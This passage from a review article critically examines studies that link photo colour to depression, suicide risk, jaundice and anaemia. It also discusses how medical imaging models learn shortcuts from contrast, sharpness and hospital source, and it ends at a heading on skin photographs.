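The researchers also describe the depressed group as preferring bluer images, but their figures do not support this. Average blue, on a scale from 0 to 255, was 120 in the depressed group's pictures and 134 in the other group's. This doesn't prove that the depressed group's pictures were less blue either, since a darker picture has less red, green and blue. Comparing average hues would have settled the question, but the published table of differences doesn't include them.

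The kind of pictures people share may explain some of the greyness. The depressed group shared more images containing text, often gloomy quotations, which are typically a few dark words on a plain background. Pictures of text were also more common among users with high estimated depression in Guntuku and colleagues' larger group. Age could matter too. Among users who stated their age, the median was 17 in the depressed group and 19 in the other, and profile pictures became more saturated from the teens to the early forties. A two-year difference looks too small to explain the whole gap, but only about 5% of the comparison group had stated their age.

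Accuracy was between 68% and 71% with image features alone, including faces and facial expressions, compared with 55% from calling every user healthy. Adding text and social connections raised it to 90%. The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the judges who labelled the users also used what they wrote. A depressed person who never tweets about it is labelled healthy in these data, and a model that flags that person is marked wrong.

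In *A Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection during Covid-19 via Harvesting Social Media*, Anshul, Pranav and colleagues (2025) labelled Twitter users as depressed if they had posted a sentence such as "I was diagnosed with depression". For the comparison group, they picked users at random and then checked by hand that their tweets showed no hopelessness or negative talk. With 760 users in each group, their system reached an accuracy of 91.7%. The system reads the tweets as well as the pictures, so it can score well partly by detecting the hopelessness and negative talk that the researchers had screened out of the comparison group. It also uses a neural network to turn each picture into 128 numbers, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how much colour contributed.

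### A confirmed diagnosis

Only one of these studies compared photos from patients with clinically confirmed diagnoses to photos from healthy people. Hänsel and colleagues recruited people aged 15 to 35 with schizophrenia or a related disorder, mostly through a hospital's early treatment programme. They took the diagnoses from clinical interviews and medical records, and screened the healthy volunteers for psychiatric illness. They matched 34 patients with 34 volunteers on age, sex and race, but the match was rough, since 44% of the patients and 21% of the volunteers were African American. Participants provided their complete Instagram archives, and the researchers compared people rather than single photos or days.

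The patients' photos were less saturated (78 against 84 on a scale from 0 to 255) and less colourful. They were also slightly darker, but neither that difference nor the difference in hue was significant. On the usual colour circle, the average hue was 51° for the patients and 62° for the volunteers. Both are close to yellow, which is roughly opposite blue. The patients had the lower hue value, whereas Reece and Danforth found a higher one in depression.

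These results are fragile because the sample was so small. The researchers tested 17 colour measures and report no correction for multiple testing. The p-values were 0.033 for saturation and 0.005 for colourfulness, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 17 tests, though that is harsh here because many of the measures overlap. The archives had no information about filters or phone models, so the researchers could not check whether either explained the difference. The patients' photos were narrower on average, at 976 pixels against 1,017, which may be a sign of different phones.

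### What a significant difference is worth for one person

A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if the groups were the same, but not how well that difference separates individuals. A useful starting point for that is Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

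If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation, d converts directly into an AUC. Pick one ill and one healthy person at random and subtract one score from the other. On average, the difference is d standard deviations. Because both scores vary, the difference itself has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single score. The chance that it has the expected sign is therefore:

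AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Applied to the results of Hänsel and colleagues, the formula gives:

| Measure (lower in patients) | d | p-value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces per photo | 1.03 | < 0.001 | 0.77 |
| Colourfulness | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.69 |
| Saturation | 0.53 | 0.033 | 0.65 |
| Value | 0.44 | 0.073 | 0.62 |
| Hue | 0.37 | 0.129 | 0.60 |

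If one patient and one healthy volunteer were picked at random, the patient would have the less saturated photos about 65% of the time. The number of faces in the photos would distinguish the two people better than any of the colour measures.

Screening is harder than comparing two people. With a cut-off halfway between the two groups' average saturation, sensitivity and specificity would both be about 0.60. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have the disorder. The cut-off would flag 60 of them and 3,960 of the 9,900 healthy people, so about one in 67 of the people flagged would be ill.

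Even these figures are uncertain. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval for the saturation effect of −1.21 to 0.16, which includes zero and so is inconsistent with a p-value of 0.033. The usual formula for two groups of 34 gives a narrower interval, from −1.01 to −0.05. That corresponds to an AUC between 0.51 and 0.76, or from almost useless to moderately informative. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, so the true AUC is more likely to be below 0.65 than above it.

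A similar conversion works for correlations. If two scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with correlation r, the chance that the person with the higher value on one also has the higher value on the other is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. This measure is slightly stricter than an AUC because it includes pairs of people with nearly identical questionnaire scores. For Guntuku and colleagues' colour model, the chance is 0.65 with the estimates from tweets and 0.52 with the questionnaire.

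### Loneliness and suicide risk

Two further studies asked participants directly about their state of mind, although neither measured diagnosed depression. Kim, Nan and Kim (2021), in *Exploration of the Relationships Among Narcissism, Life Satisfaction, and Loneliness*, collected 25,394 Instagram photos from 179 South Korean university students. Lonelier students tended to post photos with less variation in colour and brightness within each picture and a smaller share of red, orange and yellow pixels. The correlations were all close to −0.2, so the lonelier of two random students would have the less varied photos about 57% of the time.

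The smaller share of warm colours is the closest these studies come to supporting the idea that unhappy people post bluer photos. Black-and-white pictures probably did not cause it. The researchers used OpenCV, which counts grey as red, so such pictures would have raised the share unless the code excluded them.

Life satisfaction had no significant link with any colour feature in the same students. If colour reflected general unhappiness, it should be linked to both loneliness and life satisfaction. The loneliness result could be specific to loneliness, or it could be a chance finding, since testing many correlations tends to produce some.

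The study also includes predictive models. Their error for loneliness was about 0.63 points on a five-point scale, which the researchers judged acceptable because studies of other traits had reported similar errors. That comparison isn't very informative, because predicting the average score for everybody gives an error equal to the standard deviation, which can be small if most people give similar answers.

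Badian, Ophir and colleagues (2024) predicted suicide risk from Facebook images in *Social Media Images Can Predict Suicide Risk Using Interpretable Large Language-Vision Models*. They recruited 841 Facebook users and collected 177,220 of their images. On an established questionnaire, 92 of the users scored above a strict cut-off for high risk. The researchers used CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a caption fits an image, to choose between captions such as "a dark photo" and "a bright photo". They averaged each of 24 such scores over each person's images and fed the averages into a logistic regression. The mean AUC over 1,000 random splits of the sample was 0.720. The paper also gives this as a d of 0.82, which matches the formula above.

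The average score for "a dark photo" was 0.50 in the high-risk group and 0.41 in the rest. This works out to a d of about 0.51 and an AUC of about 0.64, a much larger difference than the brightness gap in Reece and Danforth's data. But CLIP was trained on captions written by people, who also call a photo dark when its subject is grim. Its score may therefore reflect mood or content as well as pixel brightness.

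Negative feeling, also scored with CLIP, separated the groups better. Its d was about 0.81, so it alone did roughly as well as the full model. The high-risk group was also younger, averaging 33 years against 37, and age alone would give an AUC of about 0.61. The model did not adjust for age.

*Exploring the Utility of Community-Generated Social Media Content for Detecting Depression* (Ricard, Marsch and colleagues, 2018) used Instagram data but no measurements of the photos, so it did not test the link between colour and depression. It analysed captions, comments, likes and posting activity from the accounts of 749 people who had completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. The best model had an AUC of about 0.72, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way because the test group included only eight depressed people.

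The result is not evidence for or against a colour link, but the sample was large enough for a useful test. With 69 people above the cut-off and 680 below it, a comparison of average saturation would have had a good chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.35, well below what Hänsel and colleagues found.

### Phone screens and vision-language models

More recent models can process a whole image, including any text in it, without anyone choosing colour features beforehand, so they could in principle find signs that simple averages miss. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained such models on screenshots from people who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. For 28 days, software captured participants' screens every five seconds during use, and several times a day they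 answered questions about whether they were having suicidal thoughts at that moment. The analysis covers 70 people and about 2.5 million screenshots from the two hours before each set of questions.

When the researchers trained a model on the first 70% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest, its AUC was 0.83. When they trained it on half of the people and tested it on the other half, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

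A further check helps explain the gap. The researchers replaced each prediction in the first test with that person's average prediction, which removed any information about when the person felt worse. The AUC rose slightly, to 0.86, so most of the model's success came from learning which participants often had suicidal thoughts. The model also picked up some changes over time, with a median AUC within a single person of 0.70 among participants whose answers varied.

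Testing on later data from the same people is legitimate for monitoring patients whose earlier data trained the model, which is one of the uses the researchers intended. It would be misleading as evidence that the model could screen new people. The researchers also caution that about 35 people may have been too few for the model to learn anything general, so the chance-level result does not prove that no general signs exist. They did not measure colour, and a phone screen is very different from a photo that somebody chose to post. Still, as with the voice recordings in Sha and colleagues' study, much of the score depended on having earlier data from the same people.

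### Which findings recur

Some of the remaining evidence is second-hand. Hänsel and colleagues describe a study by Birnbaum and colleagues in which patients with schizophrenia-type or mood disorders posted Facebook photos with lower contrast than healthy people did. The mood disorder group's photos also tended to be bluer and more yellow. Hänsel and colleagues also cite Manikonda and De Choudhury, who found high saturation in Instagram images with hashtags about mental illness, the opposite of the usual result. But nobody knows whether the people who posted those images were ill.

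The table below lists the main colour findings. Its last column gives the chance of correctly ranking two random people, or two user-days for Reece and Danforth, from each feature alone. The figures for Guntuku and colleagues are adjusted for age and gender, and use depression estimated from tweets.

| Finding | Studies that found it | Studies that did not | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower saturation or colourfulness | Reece and Danforth; Guntuku and colleagues (tweets); Yazdavar and colleagues; Hänsel and colleagues | Guntuku and colleagues (questionnaire) | 0.52 (Reece and Danforth), 0.56 (Guntuku), 0.65 to 0.69 (Hänsel) |
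| More greyscale photos | Guntuku and colleagues (tweets) | Guntuku and colleagues (questionnaire) | 0.60 |
| Darker photos | Reece and Danforth; Guntuku and colleagues (tweets); Badian and colleagues (suicide risk, as judged by CLIP) | Guntuku and colleagues (questionnaire); Hänsel and colleagues (same direction, not significant) | 0.52 (Reece and Danforth), 0.53 (Guntuku), 0.64 (Badian) |
| Fewer hues or less variation in colour | Guntuku and colleagues (tweets); Kim and colleagues (loneliness) | Guntuku and colleagues (questionnaire); Hänsel and colleagues | 0.57 in both |
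| Bluer hue | Reece and Danforth | Hänsel and colleagues; Yazdavar and colleagues (claimed, but average blue was lower) | A difference of about 2° in Reece and Danforth's data |

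## When is colour a sign of the condition, and when does it only go along with it?

A colour difference between the photos of ill and healthy people can arise in four ways. How well we can expect a model to work on photos of new people depends on which of these caused the difference.

| How colour comes to predict the diagnosis | Example | In a new population |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sign: the condition changes what the camera records | Jaundice turns a baby's skin yellow | Should keep working, though the best cut-off may move |
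| Indirect sign: the condition changes a habit, and the habit changes the image | Depression makes people choose black-and-white filters | Works where ill people have the same habit and can still act on it |
| Confounding: a third factor affects both | Age affects the risk of illness and the taste in filters | Works only where the third factor goes with the illness in the same way, and can reverse |
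| Dataset difference: researchers recruited, photographed or labelled the groups differently | A clinic photographs its patients with one camera and volunteers with another | No reason to work |

One dataset can combine several of these. In Reece and Danforth's study, depression may have changed which filters people chose. Age or gender may also have affected both mood and photos, since colour varied with age and gender on Twitter. The two groups also came from separate surveys. Labels can create a difference too. Yazdavar and colleagues had judges label users based on what those users wrote, so a model could learn the picture habits of people who talk openly about depression.

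### A gap that disappears within each type of phone

Suppose 200 users of a photo platform have a diagnosis of depression and 800 do not. Of the diagnosed users, 140 have old phones, compared with 320 of the others. Old phones produce dark photos 60% of the time and new ones 20%, whatever the diagnosis. If everybody posts one photo, the expected counts are:

| | Diagnosed: users | Diagnosed: dark photos | Others: users | Others: dark photos |
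|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone | 140 | 84 (60%) | 320 | 192 (60%) |
| New phone | 60 | 12 (20%) | 480 | 96 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 96 (48%) | 800 | 288 (36%) |

Diagnosed users post more dark photos overall, but there is no difference between users with the same type of phone. The rule "dark means depressed" has a sensitivity of 0.48 and a specificity of 0.64, so its Youden's J is 0.12. The same figure comes from multiplying two gaps:

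J = (0.70 − 0.40) × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.12

The first gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of people who own old phones, and the second is the effect of the phone on darkness. As with the hospital scanners, J is 0 when both groups are equally likely to own old phones, and negative when diagnosed users are less likely to own them.

More photos per person would make the rule look better. With 100 photos each, and no tendency for dark photos to cluster, a model could identify almost everyone's type of phone from their share of dark photos. J would rise to 0.30, nearly matching the 0.32 for general practitioners in Reece and Danforth's comparison, even though depression has no effect on anyone's photos in this example.

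Comparing users with the same phone exposes the problem, provided that somebody recorded the phones. But the same counts could also arise if depression reduces people's income and they therefore keep their old phones for longer. In that case, colour is an indirect sign of depression, with the phone as a step between them, and adjusting for phone type would remove a real effect of the illness. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether people started to have older phones than others before or after they became ill.

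### Do depressed people prefer grey?

*The Manchester Color Wheel* (Carruthers, Morris and colleagues, 2010) found that depressed people had no preference for darker, greyer colours, although Reece and Danforth cite it as evidence that they do. The usual argument that colour is an indirect sign of depression starts from this supposed preference.

The Manchester researchers gave a printed wheel of 38 colours to 105 healthy, 108 anxious and 110 depressed people, whom they classified with a questionnaire. They asked which colour people felt most drawn to, which was their favourite, and whether they associated their mood over the last few months with a colour. The same yellow attracted the most people in all three groups, and blues were the most common favourites. Only two people chose white or a shade of grey as their favourite.

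In the depressed group, 79% named a colour for their mood, compared with 39% of the healthy group. Among those who named one, 72% of the depressed people and 17% of the healthy people chose a colour that other healthy volunteers had tended to rate as negative. The depressed group's most common choices were two greys.

The mood question does surprisingly well as a test for depression. If people who named no colour count as negative, it flags 57% of the depressed group and 7% of the healthy group, for a J of about 0.51, compared with 0.18 for Reece and Danforth's All-data model. The comparison favours the mood question because the healthy group excluded anyone with a high anxiety or depression score. Asking people the colour of their mood is also close to asking them how they feel.

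The results from Carruthers and colleagues therefore support a narrower idea, that depressed people use grey to describe their mood. Their photos might be greyer if they post to show how they feel, but the study gives no reason to expect a difference if they post pictures because they like them. A photo's colours can also depend on its subject, place and audience, none of which affects the choice of a patch on a printed wheel.

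Reece and Danforth also cite Barrick, Taylor and Correa (2002) as finding that people who identified more with depression were more likely to perceive their surroundings as grey or lacking in colour. The correlation alone cannot show whether the link is "biology or metaphor", in the words of that paper's title, because someone who calls the world grey may be describing a mood. The wider literature is inconsistent. Yazdavar and colleagues mention a preference for darker shades in depression, but also an earlier report of a correlation between depressive behaviour and choosing yellow, which was the healthy group's most common mood colour in Manchester.

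### Contrast and the retina

Depression might instead change vision. To test this, researchers place an electrode against the eye and record the retina's electrical response to a checkerboard whose black and white squares keep swapping places. The response normally grows with the pattern's contrast, and the rate of growth is called the contrast gain.

*Replication of Reduced Pattern Electroretinogram Amplitudes in Depression With Improved Recording Parameters* (Friedel, Tebartz van Elst and colleagues, 2021) summarises the earlier results. Bubl and colleagues found a contrast gain about 50% lower in 40 depressed patients than in 40 healthy people, and a follow-up study found that it returned to normal when patients recovered. This would be expected if the difference came from the illness rather than a lasting trait. But Fam and colleagues found a normal contrast gain in 20 patients. In their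 own pilot study of 12 patients and 12 healthy people, Friedel and colleagues found that the response to the finest pattern was up to 25% weaker in the patients.

*Reduced contrast sensitivity, pattern electroretinogram ratio, and diminished a-wave amplitude* (Friedel, Tebartz van Elst and colleagues, 2024) reports a less clear effect in a larger sample of 30 severely depressed patients and 42 healthy people. The retinal responses did not differ significantly between the groups. The ratio between the responses to a fine and a coarse pattern was 11% lower in the patients, but it did not correlate significantly with the severity of their symptoms. In the nine patients who were not taking antidepressants, the ratio was about 7% higher than in the healthy group. These nine were also younger than the other patients, so medication or age could be involved.

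The same participants took a behavioural test in which they had to find the gap in a faint ring. The median patient needed a contrast of about 1.5%, compared with 1.0% for the median healthy person (converted from the logarithmic scores). The difference was clear, but the researchers warn that poor concentration, a symptom of depression, may have contributed to it. Both contrasts are barely visible, and most of what people notice in a photo has far higher contrast.

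Another experiment suggests that some patterns may look stronger to depressed people than to healthy people. A striped patch normally appears to have less contrast when other stripes surround it. In *Alterations in center-surround contrast suppression in patients with major depressive disorder* (2024), this effect was 45% weaker in 21 patients than in 23 healthy people when the stripes were fine and the contrast was high.

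None of these experiments measured how vivid colours looked. *Seeing Through Feeling*, a 2026 review, concludes that depression can alter contrast processing but that patients do not literally see the world in grey.

Duller vision would not necessarily lead to duller photos. A person who sees all colours as faded would see the photo as faded too, so an accurate photo would still match the scene. If they edited it to look as vivid as they remembered the world before the illness, they would have to add colour. Depression could explain greyer photos only if it changed what people want to show, and the retinal studies did not test that.

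### A retracted study of sadness

In 2015, Thorstenson, Pazda and Elliot reported in *Psychological Science* that sadness impaired colour perception. They showed students a sad, happy or neutral film clip, then asked them to identify faint patches as red, yellow, green or blue. The sad group reportedly did worse on blue and yellow but not on red and green. The argument depended on that difference, because sad people might do worse at any task by making less effort.

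The journal retracted the paper within months, at the authors' request according to its retraction notice. The editor attributed the retraction to honest mistakes, and the authors said they remained confident in the idea and would repeat the experiment, Spokane Public Radio reported in *Authors retract study that says sadness affects color perception* (2015).

The earlier study did not test whether sadness affected the perception of blue and yellow more than that of red and green. Holcombe, Brown and colleagues (2016) did so in *Does sadness impair color perception?* and found no significant difference in either experiment (p = 0.06 and p = 0.52). They also found a confounder in the film clips. The sad clip was a scene from *The Lion King* in dusty light, while the happy one showed a comedian in a warmly lit room. Eyes adapt to the colours they have just seen, so the clips could have affected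 the answers even if sadness had no effect.

In the second experiment, 49 of 130 participants identified all 12 blue patches correctly and none of the 12 yellow ones. This was even stranger than the earlier data, because someone who could not see yellow at all and guessed among the four colours would have got about three of the yellow ones right.

The retraction removed some support for the idea that low mood dulls colour, but it is not evidence that mood has no effect. Even a sound result would have been weak evidence about Instagram posts, because the study tested students during a few minutes of sadness, using patches with hardly any colour. Reece and Danforth did not cite the paper. Their case that colour is an indirect sign rests mainly on how people describe their mood, and testing it would require following the same people's moods and posts over time.

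### Jaundice and anaemia

In newborn jaundice, the condition causes the colour much more directly. Bilirubin, a yellow pigment the body makes when it breaks down red blood cells, builds up in the blood and skin. Very high levels can damage the brain. A blood test can measure bilirubin directly, so researchers can check a colour reading against the substance that causes the colour.

The main difficulty is that a camera records the light reaching it, not the colour of the skin. For each of the red, green and blue channels, to a first approximation:

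recorded value = light × camera sensitivity × share of light the skin reflects

A card with patches of known colour supplies the missing information. Suppose a grey patch reflects half the light in every channel, and in daylight the camera records it as (140, 140, 140) and the skin beside it as (168, 126, 98). Dividing the skin's values by the patch's and multiplying by 0.5 gives skin reflectances of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35. Under a yellowish lamp, the camera might record the patch as (150, 140, 100) and the skin as (180, 126, 70). The skin looks yellower, and its saturation rises from 0.42 to 0.61, but the calculation gives the same three reflectances.

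Correcting colour with a reference card works only if the same light falls on the card and the skin, and if recorded values rise in proportion to the light. Ordinary phone photos don't meet the second condition, but cards with several patches help software estimate and undo the phone's adjustments. Another method is to subtract a photo taken without flash from one taken with it. This can in principle leave only the light from the flash, whose colour is known, as long as the camera's settings stay fixed and the baby keeps still.

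Ngeow, Moosa and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Smartphone Application for Neonatal Jaundice Screening*, used a matte card with a hole in the middle and coloured squares around it. They photographed the forehead, chest and abdomen of babies in Singapore, because jaundice spreads downwards from the head as bilirubin rises. They built the model on 352 babies and tested it on 194 recruited later. The correlation between its bilirubin estimates and the blood tests was 0.84. When the researchers used an estimate of at least 13 mg/dL to predict a blood level of at least 17 mg/dL, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 70%.

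The perfect sensitivity is uncertain. The reported precision of 10% implies that only about six babies in the test group had such high levels. Finding all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%, although the paper gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. The baby's age in hours was also one of the model's strongest predictors, so the correlation is not due to colour alone.

Another app, Picterus, uses a card and takes three photos with flash and three without. *Validation of a Mobile Health Device for Neonatal Jaundice Screening* (Jiménez-Díaz, Gierman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 164 babies in Oaxaca, Mexico, 28 of whom had bilirubin levels of at least 250 µmol/L (14.6 mg/dL). The app detected 24 of the 28, with a specificity of 80%. The team, which included staff of the app's maker, chose the cut-off using the same babies, so these figures are probably somewhat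 too high. Doctors who judged by eye how far down the body the yellow had spread did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.91 against the app's 0.87.

Their paper also compares six samples from Norway, Mexico, the Philippines and Nepal. The AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.92, but the best cut-off ranged from 184 to 225 µmol/L. This pattern would be expected of a direct sign, since yellower babies have more bilirubin everywhere, although the exact reading varies with the setting. The studies used different phones and versions of the card, which may explain part of the variation.

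Anaemia, a shortage of the red protein haemoglobin, makes the inside of the lower eyelid look pale, so colour there is a direct sign of the condition. *Prediction of anemia in real-time using a smartphone camera processing conjunctival images* (Zhao, Vidwans and colleagues, 2024) tested an app on 435 emergency patients, using raw images that the phone had not adjusted for colour and brightness. The app was right about anaemia 75% of the time, but colour gave only an imprecise estimate of haemoglobin. A person with 12 g/dL, the lower end of the normal range for women, could get a reading anywhere from about 7, which is severe anaemia, to 17.

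Even when colour is a direct sign of a condition, the image can contain other signs. *Radiomic identification of anemia features in monochromatic conjunctiva photographs in school-age children* (2025) reports strong correlations between anaemia and the texture of eye photos with the colour removed.

### Skin tone

A colour card corrects for the lamp and the camera but not for melanin, the pigment that makes skin brown. Melanin absorbs more blue light than red, and bilirubin also absorbs blue. A healthy baby with darker skin can therefore resemble a jaundiced baby with lighter skin if a model uses only the amount of blue light the skin reflects.

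The two jaundice studies cannot show how much this matters. Ngeow and colleagues graded skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI. Of the 194 babies in their test group, 189 were type I or II and five were type III. The correlation for those five was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.99. The researchers had planned to photograph the whites of the eyes as a backup for babies with darker skin, but managed to do so for only 10 of the 546 babies in the study. In the Oaxaca study, staff put nearly 40% of the babies in the lightest category of a scale designed for newborns. Jiménez-Díaz and colleagues found this implausible for the local population and did not use the ratings.

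According to *Smartphone-based Anemia Screening via Conjunctival Imaging with 3D-Printed Spacer*, paleness of the inner eyelid is among the most consistent visible signs of anaemia and does not depend on skin tone. The colour of inflamed skin varies with skin tone. Increased blood flow turns pale skin red, but inflamed dark skin may look purple, brown or grey. A model that learned "red means inflamed" from pale skin would be using a direct sign of inflammation but would still miss many patients with dark skin.

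### Is a stable indirect sign a shortcut?

Suppose that depression leads people to choose greyer photos, and continues to do so for years. Whether a model that uses the greyness has learned a shortcut depends on the definition. Müller and Berens describe shortcuts as relying on factors that predict the label in the training data but are "not causally related to the target task". On a natural reading, using the greyness would not be a shortcut, because depression causes it. Doctors also accept indirect signs. Psychiatrists note whether a patient has stopped washing or changing clothes, and these habits vary with money and culture too.

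The definition by Geirhos and colleagues depends on what happens when conditions change, which is a reason to be stricter about what counts as a sign. A habit can change while the illness stays the same, for example if an app drops its black-and-white filter or everyone starts using it. A psychiatrist who notices dirty clothes can ask whether the washing machine is broken, but a model that receives only average colours cannot tell low mood from a fondness for black-and-white photography.

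If the sign kept working across platforms, years and age groups, it would not be a shortcut under the second definition either. The disagreement is about signs that have worked in only one setting. To defend such a sign, researchers would have to show either a causal link, meaning that the illness changes the habit, or stability, meaning that the sign still works after conditions change. Studies of photo colour in depression have so far established neither.

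## Where have colour, brightness and image processing misled models of medical images?

A shortcut is usually easier to tell from a genuine sign in medical images than in people's own photos. Hospitals choose their X-ray machines for reasons unrelated to any one patient's lungs, so a model that detects pneumonia by recognising the machine has learned a shortcut. Showing that a model does this is harder. The most direct test is to change only the suspected cue in an image and see whether the prediction changes. Many researchers have instead tested a model at another hospital. A fall in accuracy there may be due to a shortcut, but it may also be due to differences in the patients, the labels or how the images were prepared.

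### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

An X-ray has no colour, but its contrast and sharpness vary between hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the type and age of the machine, its hardware, the manufacturer's processing software and the settings technologists choose.

A model can use such differences to identify the hospital, then use the hospital to predict the diagnosis. In 2018, Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, with images from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A network correctly identified an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.86 for pneumonia. The model they trained to detect pneumonia had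 an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places, but about 0.82 on images from Indiana University. This drop is consistent with the model relying partly on the hospital, though Indiana's cases may simply have been harder to diagnose. The results also don't show which image features distinguished the hospitals.

The same problem returned during the pandemic, when some developers combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other people from another. As Zhang and colleagues recount, DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that a model trained this way learned to recognise the source, partly from the lead marker that technologists place in the picture to show which way round the patient is. Other developers tried to remove such objects by keeping only the lungs in each image. Their model's scores were nearly perfect, but its performance still did not carry over to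 real clinical data.

### Contrast and sharpness in COVID-19 X-rays

Zhang and colleagues suspected that contrast and sharpness were among the cues left inside the lungs. This is hard to check because pneumonia makes parts of the lung hazier, which also changes the contrast. To avoid this problem, they used 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings, split them at random into two halves and changed the contrast of one half. Contrast was the only systematic difference between the halves, so a network trained to tell them apart could only learn contrast. They trained a second set of networks on sharpness in the same way.

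The researchers first tried the detectors on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where patients with and without COVID-19 had come to the same hospitals during the same eight months. A detector should find almost no difference there, and the AUCs for five network designs were between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers deliberately altered the contrast or sharpness of the X-rays in one class, the detectors separated the classes perfectly.

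The table shows how well one of the network designs then separated the two classes in other collections. An AUC of 0.05 separates the classes as clearly as one of 0.95, but in the opposite direction.

| Collection | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public, from many sources) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (11 hospitals around Valencia, Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
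| MIDRC (public, several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real against synthetic X-rays, no COVID-19 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

In COVIDx, contrast or sharpness alone largely separated the positive images from the negative ones. The disease is unlikely to explain this, because the same contrast and sharpness detectors found almost no difference between positive and negative images at Henry Ford, where the positive patients also had COVID-19.

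The paper describes the Wisconsin, BIMCV and MIDRC images as free of such shortcuts, but contrast in BIMCV and sharpness in MIDRC both meet its own criterion for a shortcut, an AUC significantly different from 0.5. Cues this weak would be of little use to a model, though.

The synthetic images came from RoentGen, a program that generates X-rays from a written description. They look convincing, but their contrast distinguishes them from real X-rays almost every time. If a developer added synthetic X-rays of a rare disease to make up for a shortage of real ones, contrast would become a cue to the disease.

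The team then trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, and tested both elsewhere. The table gives their AUCs.

| Trained on | Same source | Wisconsin | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone comparing the two models only on images from their own sources would have chosen the one that barely works anywhere else.

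Contrast and sharpness probably contributed to the COVIDx model's drop in performance, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. Neither detector came close to 1.00 on COVIDx, so the model probably used other information too, such as markers or real signs of disease. The images had also gone through different software. The researchers resized the COVIDx images as they were, but converted all the others from the hospitals' original files with default brightness and contrast settings. The COVIDx model was therefore tested on images with new processing as well as from new hospitals, while only the hospitals were new for the Henry Ford model. Retraining the COVIDx model after matching the contrast and sharpness of its two classes would show how much those two properties mattered.

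### A correction that may have added a cue

Researchers still train models on mixed collections of this kind. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one with 21,165 images in four classes: normal, lung opacity, COVID-19 and viral pneumonia. They wanted a model that does not depend too heavily on any one of brightness, texture and shape.

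During training, they altered the lung area of each X-ray in three ways. They blurred it to weaken texture, shuffled a 4-by-4 grid of tiles to disturb shape, and halved the pixel values to reduce brightness. If Δ is the amount by which an alteration lowers the model's score for the correct class, the training adds this penalty:

penalty = (Δ_texture − Δ_mean)² + (Δ_shape − Δ_mean)² + (Δ_brightness − Δ_mean)²

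The penalty is zero when the three alterations matter equally and grows when one matters much more than the others. A second penalty applies when the model attends more to the area outside the lungs than to the lungs. With both penalties, the F1 of DenseNet-121, a widely used network, rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

That rise is not evidence that the model relies less on shortcuts, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

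The researchers may also have introduced a new shortcut when they balanced the classes at 5,000 images each. They discarded some of the normal and lung opacity images, and added flipped, rotated, blurred or brightness-adjusted copies to the two smaller classes, COVID-19 and viral pneumonia. Subtracting the number of original images from 5,000 shows that about 73% of the viral pneumonia images and 28% of the COVID-19 images were altered copies. The other two classes had none, so any X-ray the researchers had blurred or rotated was from one of the two viral classes.

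They made these copies before splitting the images into two halves for training and testing. If the split was random, about 85% of the viral pneumonia images in the test half would have had another version of the same X-ray in the training half. This could have raised the scores of both the old and the new model, so it does not by itself explain the improvement, but it makes both scores hard to trust.

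Perhaps the three properties should not matter equally. Pneumonia appears on an X-ray as a whiter area, so a good model should depend partly on brightness. The penalty does not distinguish this brightness from brightness caused by a particular machine.

### Recognising race from an X-ray

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, including X-rays, although human experts could see no sign of it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can use race as a shortcut when it correlates with the diagnosis in the training data, and nobody looking at the images would notice.

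Lotter found in 2024 that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influenced the race that models predicted, partly because some settings were more common in some groups than in others in the datasets. Earlier work had found that diagnostic models missed disease more often in some underserved groups. When Lotter recalibrated the models to allow for technical differences, without using anyone's race, this gap shrank. This suggests that some of the gap came from how hospitals had imaged the patients rather than from the patients' bodies.

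A model that can recognise race may not use it in a diagnosis. Achara and colleagues cite research in which clinical models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always make their predictions unfair. To test whether a suspect model used such information, they compared it with one model trained on balanced data and another trained to recognise the patient's sex. If the suspect model has learned to recognise sex, the parts of the image that most affect its output should resemble those that most affect the sex model's output.

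They tested this on several kinds of images, including chest X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs, and the resemblance depended on how strongly sex and diagnosis were correlated in the training data. The evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and the study was about sex rather than race. Comparing regions is also less suited to a cue such as overall brightness, which has no specific location in the image.

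### Skin photographs and coloured patches

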